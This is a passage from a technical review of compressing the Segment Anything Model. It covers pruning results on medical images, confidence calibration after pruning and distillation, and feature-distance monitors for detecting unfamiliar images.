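The sums run over the weights in the group, and α can differ between transformer blocks. Suppose a weight was 0.5 in SAM and is 0.1 in MedSAM, and both F values are 1. Its zero cost is 0.005 and its reset cost is 0.08, so the reset cost protects a weight that the zero cost alone would mark as safe to remove. That protection is questionable, because the reset cost measures the harm from returning a weight to its SAM value, whereas pruning sets it to zero.

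Two further changes are meant to protect outlines and unusual datasets. The loss behind the gradients gives pixels near the true outline four times the usual weight in its pixel-by-pixel term, so groups that affect outlines score higher. MedCore also calculates a separate score for each dataset and combines them:

final score = weighted mean of the dataset scores + 0.3 · their variance

A head that scores 1 on each of three equally weighted datasets has the same mean as one that scores 0, 0 and 3. Their variances are 0 and 2, so their final scores are 1 and 1.6, and MedCore removes the first head sooner.

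For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 128 scoring images from three collections of bowel polyps. They pruned the heads, retrained briefly, scored the feed-forward connections again in the smaller network, and pruned those. They then fine-tuned the network on the target dataset. They acknowledge that a small or biased set of scoring images can leave rare structures poorly protected from pruning.

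### High Dice, looser outlines

The table gives average results on the three polyp collections. The parameter counts appear to cover only the encoder, since 89.7 million matches Alberts's figure for it.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Dice | Boundary F1 | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM as released | 89.7 | 0.9191 | 0.5321 | 21.29 |
| MedSAM, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 0.9578 | 0.6809 | 5.11 |
| MedCore, 60.0% removed | 35.8 | 0.9549 | 0.6388 | 5.14 |
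| MedCore, 86.6% removed | 12.1 | 0.9550 | 0.6462 | 5.12 |

Both pruned models outperformed MedSAM as released, but they had been fine-tuned. Compared with the fine-tuned original, the model with 60% fewer parameters scored only 0.003 lower on Dice but 0.042 lower on boundary F1, while HD95 barely changed. Many small shifts in the outline would produce this pattern, because boundary F1 counts contour points outside a tolerance and HD95 depends on the largest distances.

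All seven pruned versions that Zhang and colleagues report scored within 0.006 of the fine-tuned original on Dice but at least 0.030 lower on boundary F1. Because the gap appears in all seven, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking among the pruned versions is less reliable. The smallest has a higher boundary F1 than the one with three times as many parameters, perhaps because it went through a second round of pruning and retraining.

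The averages leave out even more on heart scans. The table compares MedSAM with a version fine-tuned after 72% of its parameters were removed.

| Structure | Dice, before → after | Boundary F1, before → after | HD95, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle | 0.793 → 0.817 | 0.769 → 0.712 | 7.20 → 5.87 |
| Left ventricle | 0.924 → 0.907 | 0.823 → 0.745 | 2.58 → 4.65 |
| Right ventricle | 0.958 → 0.946 | 0.881 → 0.795 | 0.87 → 1.51 |
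| Average | 0.892 → 0.890 | 0.824 → 0.751 | 3.55 → 4.01 |

After pruning, average Dice fell by about 0.001 and average boundary F1 by 0.073. Segmentation of the heart muscle, which appears as a thin ring, improved on Dice and HD95 but got worse on boundary F1. Judged by Dice and HD95 alone, pruning would have appeared to help.

The baseline in this comparison is somewhat uncertain, because the released MedSAM had a median Dice of only 32% for heart muscle when Alberts tested it on scans from the same collection. The two studies may have used different prompts, image preparation or weights.

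### How much the scoring method helps

Zhang and colleagues also compared MedCore's score with other ways of choosing what to remove. They used each method to prune the same encoder by the same amount, then gave each pruned encoder the same brief retraining, without the final fine-tuning. The table gives the results on polyps at 60% pruning.

| Method | Dice | Boundary F1 | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|
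| Magnitude | 0.824 | 0.167 | 43.60 |
| Random choice | 0.839 | 0.227 | 40.16 |
| Ordinary Fisher score | 0.885 | 0.386 | 29.44 |
| MedCore | 0.891 | 0.408 | 27.07 |

Pruning at random worked better than pruning by magnitude, as in the SlimSAM experiments. MedCore outperformed the ordinary Fisher score, but the difference was small compared with the effect of fine-tuning, which later raised MedCore's boundary F1 from 0.408 to 0.639. The difference was larger at the heaviest pruning level, where MedCore scored 0.254 against 0.205 for the ordinary Fisher score.

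The extra weight on outlines is the part of the method most worth copying, because removing it alone lowered boundary F1 at all five pruning settings tested, by between 0.005 and 0.127. Removing either of the other two parts alone had mixed effects. Without the reset cost, boundary F1 fell by 0.082 at one setting but rose by 0.048 at another. Without the variance term, it fell by 0.080 and rose by 0.067 at the same two settings.

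### Attention heads and feed-forward connections

Boundary leverage is the estimated movement of the outline per unit of compression. Zhang and colleagues measured it on 384 polyp images while pruning heads and feed-forward connections in 49 combinations. They used the 95th percentile of the movement near the outline to match HD95.

In the results, median leverage was 3.961 for heads and 1.372 for feed-forward connections, a ratio of 2.887. The introduction gives the same ratio, but the abstract gives it as 2,887 because of a misplaced decimal point.

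A threefold difference is still large enough to affect how an engineer prunes. Heads had higher leverage than feed-forward connections in all 15 paired comparisons, and pruning them reduced boundary F1 by 2.6 times as much for each percent of parameters removed. The damage wasn't specific to outlines, because pruning heads also changed logits across the whole image about three times as much as pruning feed-forward connections did. Heads seem to matter more per parameter everywhere in the image, but the change becomes visible at the outline. For MedSAM, it is safer to prune mostly from the feed-forward layers.

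### Eleven targets in one pruned MedSAM

MedCore's main results cover one kind of target, whereas Alberts tested pruning on seven kinds of medical image, which he divided into eleven subsets by structure or test set. The pruned model kept one of the twelve attention heads in each block and 256 of the 3,072 neurons, a cut of 91.7% in each. The table compares its Dice score, in percent, with that of the fine-tuned but unpruned model. The lower quartile is the score that a quarter of the cases fall below.

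| Target | Median, unpruned | Median, pruned | Change in median | Change in lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic cup | 84.88 | 87.96 | +3.08 | +9.67 |
| Optic disc | 96.29 | 96.73 | +0.44 | +0.93 |
| Foetal head | 98.16 | 98.05 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Left ventricle | 95.47 | 95.00 | −0.47 | +1.05 |
| Lungs | 98.29 | 96.74 | −1.55 | −2.64 |
| Right ventricle | 94.98 | 93.16 | −1.82 | −2.67 |
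| Adrenal tumour | 95.02 | 92.85 | −2.17 | −3.95 |
| Heart muscle | 89.50 | 86.97 | −2.53 | −3.80 |
| Bowel polyp | 96.55 | 93.64 | −2.91 | −5.17 |
| Glands, test set A | 94.04 | 89.12 | −4.92 | −6.24 |
| Glands, test set B | 90.95 | 82.35 | −8.60 | −10.30 |

The median fell by about 2 points on average, but that average doesn't represent the change for the optic cup or the glands. The medians also understate the harm to difficult cases. The median fell for nine targets, and for eight of those the lower quartile fell by more than the median. Alberts warns that a model can keep its median while failing on individual patients.

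These losses show uneven damage within MedSAM's intended use. They don't show that pruning makes MedSAM fail on unfamiliar images, because Alberts had fine-tuned both models on training images from the same seven collections as the test images. The results also come from a single training run per setting.

The gain on the optic cup needs the same caution, because fine-tuning had already lowered the median from 91.28 to 84.88 and pruning recovered less than half of that loss. Alberts suggests that the penalty used to shrink weights also reduced overfitting. The pruned model is still worse than the released MedSAM, by 3.3 points on the optic cup and 12.8 points on the second gland test set.

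Pruning may have harmed gland segmentation most because of the glands' shape. In Alberts's example from test set A, the pruned model followed the thin, textured gland boundary only loosely, while keeping the hollow ring of heart muscle and the gap between the lungs. But gland images were also the rarest in the fine-tuning set, at 77 of 5,452. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but an engineer could test them by adding more gland images and pruning again.

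Alberts also removed all twelve transformer blocks, leaving almost nothing of the encoder. The resulting model mostly filled the box prompt with a single rounded shape. It still achieved a median Dice of 93.07% on foetal heads, because a rounded shape inside an accurate box nearly matches a foetal head. It scored 54.84% on the lungs and 45.20% on the heart muscle. A high Dice on compact objects with accurate boxes is therefore weak evidence that a compressed encoder still works, and hollow, thin and divided targets are a much harder test.

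## Confidence and calibration after compression

A compressed model can keep its accuracy while its confidence scores become less reliable. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pixels with a confidence of 0.9. If its scores are calibrated, about 100 of those labels are wrong. If 300 are wrong, a system that acts on these labels makes three times as many mistakes as its designers planned for.

### Expected calibration error

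Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. An engineer sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total number. The 1,000 pixels above would form one bin with a gap of |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

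ECE works well for image classifiers, which make one prediction per image. In segmentation every pixel is a prediction, and most pixels are easy. Suppose 95% of the pixels in a test set are background with perfectly calibrated confidence. The other 5% lie on object boundaries, where the model's confidence is 0.9 but its accuracy is only 0.6. Then

ECE = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.015

Confidence on the boundary is off by 0.30, even though the overall ECE is only 0.015. If compression lowered boundary accuracy to 0.5, the overall ECE would rise only to 0.020. A separate ECE for pixels close to the true outline would show the change more clearly, rising from 0.30 to 0.40 in this example.

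Binning can hide errors too. If half the pixels in a bin are overconfident by 0.2 and the other half are underconfident by 0.2, the bin's gap is zero. ECE also depends on the number of bins and their boundaries, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

### Pixel confidence and predicted IoU

SAM and SAM 2 give a probability for each pixel and a predicted IoU for the whole mask, and compression could affect one without the other.

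If a user clicks on a van's door but wants the whole van, the model may return a crisp mask of the door. Nearly all the pixel probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, even though the mask has a low IoU with the van. Predicted IoU could in principle still be low, because it estimates overlap with the intended mask. On COCO photographs, *UncertainSAM* reports a correlation of only −0.44 between predicted IoU and average pixel uncertainty for the largest SAM 2 model, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

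Predicted IoU is calibrated if masks with a score of 0.8 have an average IoU of 0.8. An engineer can check this with the same binning method, using actual IoU in place of accuracy. The ranking of masks by score is worth checking separately. If every score is 0.1 too high, the ranking is still perfect, but an alarm that triggers below 0.7 won't flag masks with an IoU of 0.6.

### Calibration of pruned classifiers

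The most detailed evidence on pruning and calibration comes from image classifiers. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, pruned them, and retrained them for another 40. They tested pruning ratios from 0% to 70% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran each experiment three times. The table gives their results on clean images.

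| What they pruned | Networks | ECE compared with the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by size | VGG-19, PreResNet-110 | Lower at every ratio |
| Filters, by size | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Lower or similar up to 50%, no substantial rise above that |
| Channels, by a learned scaling factor | VGG-19, ResNet-164 | Lower or similar up to 40% (VGG-19) or 50% (ResNet-164), no substantial rise above that |

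Mitra and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy on these images was about the same or better after pruning, except that ResNet-164 lost accuracy at every severity once channel pruning reached about 60%. They suggest that networks with more channels may cope better, which fits Liebenwein and colleagues' finding that a wide network tolerated heavy pruning.

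Pruning didn't make calibration worse on corrupted images either. But at the highest severity, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by more than 400%, whether or not the network was pruned, while accuracy fell from above 90% to below 55%. An ECE of 0.03 on clean images, for example, would rise above 0.15. A pruned network can therefore be as well calibrated as the original and still be badly overconfident on corrupted images.

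These results conflict less with the earlier evidence of harm than they seem to. Hooker and colleagues found large losses on noisy images after removing 90% of the weights, whereas the models here lost at most 70%. Liebenwein and colleagues found that VGG16 and ResNet110 could lose, on average across corruptions, more than three-quarters of their weights before accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. By that measure, removing 70% of the individual weights should do little harm.

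The filter results also come from much lighter pruning than the ratios alone would indicate. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues pruned only the first layer of each block in the first of three stages. In the standard design, that stage holds roughly a twentieth of the network's weights, so a 50% ratio removes only a few percent of the network's total. The pruned networks also received 40 extra epochs of training, which the originals apparently did not, so the improvement in calibration may not come from pruning alone.

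Mitra and colleagues leave segmentation to future work. Their results are a reason to expect that moderate unstructured pruning of SAM need not harm its calibration, but they are less reassuring about removing whole attention heads and neurons.

### How distillation shapes a student's confidence

A distilled student learns its confidence from the teacher's outputs, so it matters whether those outputs still contain the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives 100 similar pixels along a faint edge a 0.7 probability of belonging to the object. About 70 of them do belong to it. For a pixel with target p and student probability q, the usual loss is

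loss = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

If a teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 pixels, and 70 of them belong to the class, a student trained on those probabilities (soft targets) minimizes its loss by also predicting 0.7. If the developer first thresholds the teacher's mask at 0.5, the target becomes 1 for all 100 pixels, and the loss keeps falling as the student's prediction approaches 1. The student can then be overconfident by as much as 0.3. Training on true masks would not have this effect, even though their labels are also 0 or 1, because 30 of the 100 pixels would be labeled 0.

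*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar difference in language models. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were confident, their confidence matched the teacher's. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident in nearly all cases, but those with the largest teachers were underconfident where the teacher was most confident.

EdgeSAM's second training stage uses thresholded teacher masks, so its pixel probabilities may be too extreme. The language-model result makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because Zhou and colleagues combined the pixel loss with a Dice loss and had already trained the encoder to match SAM's features.

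Soft targets don't help if the teacher is overconfident, because a student that copies it perfectly will be just as overconfident. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains why overconfidence is common in teachers. Cross-entropy loss on ordinary labels never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the logit of the correct class even after the network classifies the image correctly.

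The distillation temperature τ doesn't correct this, because it applies to both networks during training. A student that matches the teacher at τ = 4 has the same logits, apart from an added constant, so it is just as confident as the teacher when τ is set back to 1 for use. To change the student's confidence, the developer has to soften only the teacher's outputs. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 0 for road, pavement and grass, halving only the teacher's logits lowers the target for road from 0.87 to 0.67, and the student learns to output that value.

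*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* proposes this kind of softening. An earlier paper, *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (2021), reports that larger teachers may be so overconfident that students can't imitate them well. It found that larger teachers produced better students once the teachers were calibrated.

*Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) measured expected calibration error (ECE) in classifiers ("students") trained to copy a teacher model's features. The students were slightly less overconfident than their teachers. Adding a projector, an extra layer that converts the student's features before they are compared with the teacher's, significantly reduced the student's ECE. The researchers suspect that the projector helps because the student no longer has to reproduce the teacher's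 features exactly.

MobileSAM and EdgeSAM also use a projection layer, but they may not get the same benefit. SAM's decoder was built for the teacher's features, so the student's features still have to match them closely after the projection.

*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, 2023) combines distillation with altered training images, such as blends of two photographs or photographs with part of another pasted in. This method produced calibrated students from uncalibrated teachers without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets of small images.

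All of these measurements come from classifiers or language models. There appears to be no published ECE for a distilled SAM, either over whole images or near object outlines.

### Small and large versions of SAM 2

*UncertainSAM* evaluated the four sizes of SAM 2, from Tiny to Large, on five datasets. This is the closest available comparison, but Meta trained each size separately, so it shows the effect of model size, not compression. The table gives mean IoU, in percent, averaged over the datasets. For each prompt, these figures use whichever of the model's masks best matches the true mask.

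| Images | Tiny | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.5 | 79.6 |
| Without colour | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| JPEG compression | 59.7 | 66.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 57.1 | 65.5 |

Tiny is 3.1 points behind on unaltered images, 8.4 on noisy ones and 2.5 on blurred ones. The pruned classifiers that Hooker and colleagues tested were also particularly weak on noisy images.

On COCO, Tiny's predicted IoU was almost as informative as Large's, with a correlation with actual IoU of 0.46 compared with 0.49. Neither correlation is strong, since even Large's score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in mask quality. Correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high, so Tiny could still be more overconfident than Large.

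*UncertainSAM* introduces small add-on networks, called USAM, which estimate mask quality better than SAM's own scoring network. The scoring network uses a single output token from the decoder, while USAM also uses the mask token. The rest of SAM 2 is unchanged. On COCO, the correlation between USAM's estimates and actual IoU was 0.76 for Tiny and 0.71 for Large. USAM was trained on COCO's training images, which probably explains part of the improvement. Together, the add-on networks increased Tiny's running time from 0.122 to 0.139 seconds per image.

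A device with a small model could use confidence to decide which images to send to a larger one. *UncertainSAM* graded these choices on a scale where 0% is the worst possible selection of images and 100% is the best, so choosing at random would average 50%. Selecting by predicted IoU scored 58% on COCO and 53% on ADE20K, only slightly better than chance. This may be partly because images with low predicted IoU are often hard for both models, so switching to the larger one gains little.

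USAM has an estimator trained to predict how much better the Large model would do. The version trained on COCO scored 67% on COCO. Versions trained on two smaller datasets, DAVIS and ADE20K, scored only 54% and 55% on COCO, below SAM 2's predicted IoU, while one trained on the large SA-V collection scored 63%. An uncertainty estimator can therefore fail under distribution shift, just as the segmentation model can.

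### Uncertainty in rain, fog and shadow

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, measured how calibration changes with the weather. They attached a segmentation head to the Tiny SAM 2 encoder, fine-tuned the model on Cityscapes street scenes, and tested it on versions of those scenes with heavy artificial rain or fog. The ordinary model's mean IoU fell from 76.6% on clear images to 46.7% in rain and 54.0% in fog.

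The table compares this model with four methods for improving its uncertainty estimates, giving expected calibration error (ECE) in percent and time per image in milliseconds. Test-time augmentation averages predictions over flipped and rescaled copies of the image. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model ten times, switching off random units each time. The sub-ensemble attaches ten separately initialised heads to one encoder. Evidential learning trains the model to output the amount of evidence for each class.

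| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 656 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 315 |
| Evidential learning | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 73 |

The sub-ensemble had the lowest ECE on clear images, but its ECE was more than ten times as high in rain. Test-time augmentation was best in rain but second worst in fog, where the ordinary model was best. An engineer who chose a method by its ECE on clear images, or in one kind of bad weather, could easily choose the wrong one for other conditions.

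The extra running time is also a problem for a model compressed for speed. The sub-ensemble took more than five times as long as the ordinary model, and Monte Carlo dropout took eleven times as long.

Landgraf and colleagues also measured the share of wrong pixels that the model marked as uncertain. For the ordinary model, this was 76% on clear images and 81% in rain, so its uncertainty still identified most errors even though its ECE had risen fivefold. But they counted a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the image's median. This flags half of every image, which would be of limited use in a car.

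SAM 2 is also less accurate on images that are difficult for reasons other than weather. In *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*, Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025) assembled eight datasets with shadows, transparent objects, camouflage, lens flare and other difficulties. With a box prompt, SAM 2's mean IoU was 94.8% on one set of finely detailed objects, but 65.7% on one of the shadow datasets and 42.8% on lens flare.

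One study kept SAM 2's encoder frozen and compared four ways of mapping uncertainty across an image: altering the image, altering the prompt, varying the weights of the decoder's last layer (a Laplace approximation), and training an extra network to predict the uncertainty. The Laplace approximation gave the maps that correlated best with the model's errors.

Correlations between uncertainty and error were generally above 0.5, but some correlation is automatic because of how error was measured. A pixel's error was the distance between its predicted probability and its true label of 0 or 1. A pixel with a probability of 0.5 has the highest possible uncertainty, and its error is 0.5 whichever label is correct. The hard cases for a safety monitor are pixels that the model labels confidently but wrongly, and an overall correlation gives little information about them.

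Brouwers and colleagues also tried to correct the masks by feeding the uncertainty map back into SAM 2. This raised mean IoU on the shadow dataset from 65.7% to 67.7%, but feeding in a constant instead of the map raised it to 67.9%. The gain therefore came from other parts of the procedure, such as averaging over several versions of the last layer.

Neither study compared an original model with its compressed version. The Laplace method would probably need refitting after compression, because it uses features from the original encoder to set the variation in the last layer's weights.

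### A scoring network trained on another encoder

MobileSAM replaced SAM's encoder but kept its decoder, including the network that predicts each mask's IoU. Meta trained that network on masks made with the original encoder, so its scores may be unreliable for masks made with the new one.

Suppose the student encoder loses a faint edge between a tumour and the surrounding tissue, and the decoder then draws a clean outline in the wrong place. Because the features contain no sign of the missing edge, the scoring network could rate this mask as highly as a correct one. It could also score correct masks too low, if the student's features resemble those that accompanied bad masks in the original model. Or the scores could stay accurate, if the student learned to match the original features closely.

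This risk is a hypothesis, and no one seems to have published a test of it. The correlations for Tiny and Large don't confirm it or rule it out, because Meta trained each model with its own scoring network.

EdgeSAM has a slightly different version of the problem, because Zhou and colleagues trained its decoder further without a target for predicted IoU. They froze the input token that the decoder uses to predict IoU, but the layers that process the token changed. The network that predicts IoU from the processed token may therefore receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

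A direct test would be to run the original and compressed models on the same images and prompts and compare each model's predicted IoU with its actual IoU. If both models predict an average IoU of 0.88, but the actual average is 0.87 for the original and 0.79 for the compressed model, then compression has reduced mask quality without reducing predicted IoU.

Predicted IoU isn't fully reliable even with the original encoder. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that choosing among SAM's masks by predicted IoU gave worse results than choosing by actual IoU. It adds a few trainable weights to the scoring network and trains them to give the best mask the highest score, without changing the masks. A developer could do the same after replacing an encoder. But this training only corrects the ranking of masks for a given prompt, so an alarm with a fixed score threshold would also need the scores to match actual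 IoU.

### Temperature scaling after compression

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct pixel confidence. An engineer divides every logit z by one number T before turning it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

The engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images that the model was not trained on. Dividing each logit z by a T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The masks don't change, because z/T is positive whenever z is. Compression changes the logits, so a T fitted to the original model may be wrong for the compressed one. Refitting takes little computation because T is a single number.

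A single temperature T is a crude correction for masks. In the example at the start of this section, background confidence needs no correction, so its best T is 1, but lowering boundary confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 requires a T of about 5.4. Because background pixels far outnumber boundary pixels, the fitted T will usually suit the background better. Predicted IoU needs a separate correction, such as a table that converts each score to the average actual IoU of masks with that score.

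Correcting scores also can't restore information that the features have lost. *TAG* (2026) gives a related example from SAM 3, which scores whether a requested concept is present in an image. On ADE20K, the best method that corrected only this score reached a panoptic quality of 39.6, a measure that combines how well a model finds objects and how well it outlines them. Adapting the model's internal processing of the concept raised panoptic quality by a further 7.3 points. The experiment measured segmentation quality, not calibration error, and used an uncompressed SAM 3.

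A temperature (T) fitted on clean images may not calibrate the model on shifted ones. Suppose a compressed model assigns some pixels a logit of 2.2, which is a confidence of 0.90, but only 80% of them are correct on clean images. A T of 1.6 lowers the confidence to 0.80, which matches their accuracy. If only 65% of pixels with the same logit are correct in fog, their corrected confidence is still 0.80, which is too high by 0.15. Correcting this would take a T of about 3.5, which would make the model underconfident on clean images.

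Landgraf and colleagues didn't test temperature scaling, but their ordinary model shows that a model can be well calibrated on clean images and much less so in rain. Its ECE was below 1% on clean images, about as low as an engineer could hope for after fitting a temperature on such images, but rose to 5% in rain. Engineers who can label some images from the expected conditions should also check the fitted temperature on those images, and report the result for pixels near the outline separately.

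## Monitors that read the model's internal features

A feature-based monitor flags an image when its features are too far from those stored for familiar images. It can therefore catch an unfamiliar image even when the model is confident about its mask. But compression changes the features, and ordinary accuracy tests don't measure whether the distances between them still distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

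### Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores one feature vector for each familiar image and compares directions:

cosine distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. A new image's score is its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. With k = 10, for example, a single odd image in the stored set can't make a strange input look familiar.

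A Mahalanobis monitor stores a summary instead. In the usual version, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes, the engineer calculates the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a feature vector z,

Mahalanobis score(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

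Some papers take the square root of the score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A departure from the mean adds more to the score when the feature varies little on familiar images. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.04, a departure of 1 adds 0.25 for the first and 25 for the second. SAM has no classes, so an engineer could use a single mean for all familiar images.

The Mahalanobis score depends heavily on which features the engineer chooses. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that combining scores from several layers can help, but that layer weights tuned on one set of unfamiliar images may not suit another. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the length of feature vectors varies within and between classes and correlates with the Mahalanobis distance. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the monitor consistently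 improved detection.

An encoder such as SAM's outputs a grid of vectors, but these monitors need one vector per image. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), which deals with medical images, averages each feature over the grid. Averaging can hide small objects. If a crate on the road covers 20 of the 4,096 positions in SAM's grid, they account for only about 0.5% of the weight in the average.

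### PixOOD: a score for each part of the image

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, avoid this problem by scoring each part of the image separately. They use a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the large ViT-L version, which represents each 14×14-pixel patch by 1,024 numbers. For driving, the familiar images are Cityscapes street scenes, with 19 classes such as road and car. The engineer builds the monitor in four steps:

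1. For each class, find up to 1,000 representative feature vectors, called etalons, with a method related to k-means clustering. One mean per class is too crude because a car's wheels and windscreen have quite different features.
2. Train a small classifier on the same features to score each class.
3. Describe each familiar patch by two numbers, its class score and its distance to the nearest etalon, and fit a Gaussian distribution to these pairs. Assume a much broader Gaussian for unfamiliar patches.
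4. Flag a patch when the familiar distribution is too unlikely relative to the broad one. Set the cut-off so that the monitor rejects no more than a chosen share of familiar patches.

The distance in step 3 is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(z) = min over etalons c of ‖z − c‖

The table gives average results on three collections of road images containing unexpected objects, scored only within the road. Pixels of those objects are the positive class, so FPR95 is the rate of false alarms on normal pixels.

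| Monitor | Average precision (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence alone | 73.9 | 6.9 |
| Distance to nearest etalon alone | 81.1 | 5.7 |
| Both, one mean per class | 88.1 | 3.5 |
| Both, up to 1,000 etalons per class | 94.8 | 1.6 |

Distance was more useful than confidence, but combining them worked much better than either alone. PixOOD still wrongly flags mountains and a convertible car because Cityscapes contains nothing that looks like them. It also misses familiar-looking parts in the wrong arrangement, such as switched cables in a factory image.

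PixOOD would also be hard to fit on small hardware. With 1,000 etalons for each of 19 classes, it stores about 19.5 million numbers, twice as many as MobileSAM has parameters. It takes 1.2 seconds to process an image of about 2000×1000 pixels, or 4.7 seconds with the enlarged feature maps that gave the best results. A smaller encoder would be an obvious way to reduce these demands, but Vojíř and colleagues used ViT-L in all their experiments. Meta distilled this ViT-L from a DINOv2 encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, so distilled features can support a good monitor, at least when the distilled model is still large.

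### Accurate features with useless distances

A distance-based monitor needs familiar images to lie close together in feature space and unfamiliar ones to lie further away. A classifier or segmentation head only needs the features to contain the information that separates the classes, because training can amplify the useful features and ignore the rest.

Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2025), in *Preserving Angles Improves Feature Distillation*, give an example with a tiny DeiT encoder distilled from the class predictions of a convolutional network on ImageNet. With the encoder frozen, a linear classifier on its features labelled 93.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A nearest-neighbour monitor on the same features, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, had an AUROC of 57% for unfamiliar images that resembled CIFAR-10 and 47% for very different ones. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole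 encoder on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs rose to 96.8% and 98.7%, respectively.

The first result shows that a model can classify images accurately even when its monitor does no better than guessing. Distillation may not have caused the monitor's failure, because DeiT had not been trained on CIFAR-10 before the fine-tuning.

### Proteus: matching features through a linear layer

Proteus is a method for distilling DINOv2 encoders. The student's feature vectors are shorter than the teacher's, so the loss can't compare them directly. Proteus therefore adds a student head, which rescales each student vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix W to give a vector as long as the teacher's. With s for the student's features and t for the teacher's, and leaving out the rescaling, the basic loss is

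Proteus loss = average of ‖W s − t‖²

The full method uses three such heads. One compares the class token (a vector that summarises the whole image), another compares all the tokens, and the third compares patches hidden from the student. After training, the developer usually discards the heads and keeps the encoder. A monitor on the encoder therefore uses s, although the loss matched only W s.

For example, suppose both models have two features and W = diag(1, 0.1), which leaves the first feature unchanged and divides the second by 10.

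| Image | Student's features | After W | Teacher's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 10) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The loss is zero, yet the angle between the two images is 84 degrees in the student (cosine distance 0.90) and 45 degrees in the teacher (cosine distance 0.29).

The distortion can also reverse the ranking of images. Suppose the monitor stores image 2 as its only familiar example. A new familiar image has teacher features (1, 0.4), and an unfamiliar one has (0, 1). In the teacher, they are 23 and 45 degrees from the stored image, so the unfamiliar one is further away. In the student, their features are (1, 4) and (0, 10), which are 8 and 6 degrees from the stored image. The student's monitor therefore rates the unfamiliar image as more familiar, and changing the threshold cannot correct this ranking.

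Accuracy doesn't suffer in this example, because a linear classifier on the student's features can give the same answers as one on the teacher's by putting a tenth of the weight on the second feature.

A Mahalanobis monitor fitted to the student's features would also be unaffected in this example. Its covariance matrix would account for the second feature varying ten times as much, so the distances would match the teacher's. This may not work in practice, because real students have shorter feature vectors and match their teachers imperfectly. Mannix and colleagues tested only nearest-neighbour monitors. Another untested option is to keep the student head on the device and run the monitor on W s.

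Copying features doesn't always create this problem. MobileSAM is trained to match SAM's final feature grid directly, so a monitor that reads that grid avoids the problem, although a monitor that reads an earlier layer may not.

### CosPress: compressing the teacher's features first

Mannix and colleagues propose a different method, CosPress, which puts the extra layer on the teacher's side. A teacher head h reduces the teacher's vectors to the student's number of dimensions while preserving the angles between them as closely as possible. The student then learns to match the reduced vectors, so the loss applies directly to the features that a monitor will use.

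To train the head, CosPress turns the angles within a group of vectors into probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ)

Here cos(z_i, z_j) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and a high p(j | i) means that j is one of i's closest neighbours. CosPress calculates these probabilities for the teacher's original vectors and for the shortened ones. The head's loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much they differ, averaged over several values of τ. CosPress applies this loss to the images in a training batch and to the patches within each image. The patch-level loss matters for segmentation, which depends on how patches relate to one another.

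The student has its own loss:

student loss = average of 1 − cos(s, h(t))

Training uses both losses at the same time, but the student's loss doesn't update the head. If it did, training could make the student's task easier by distorting the angles.

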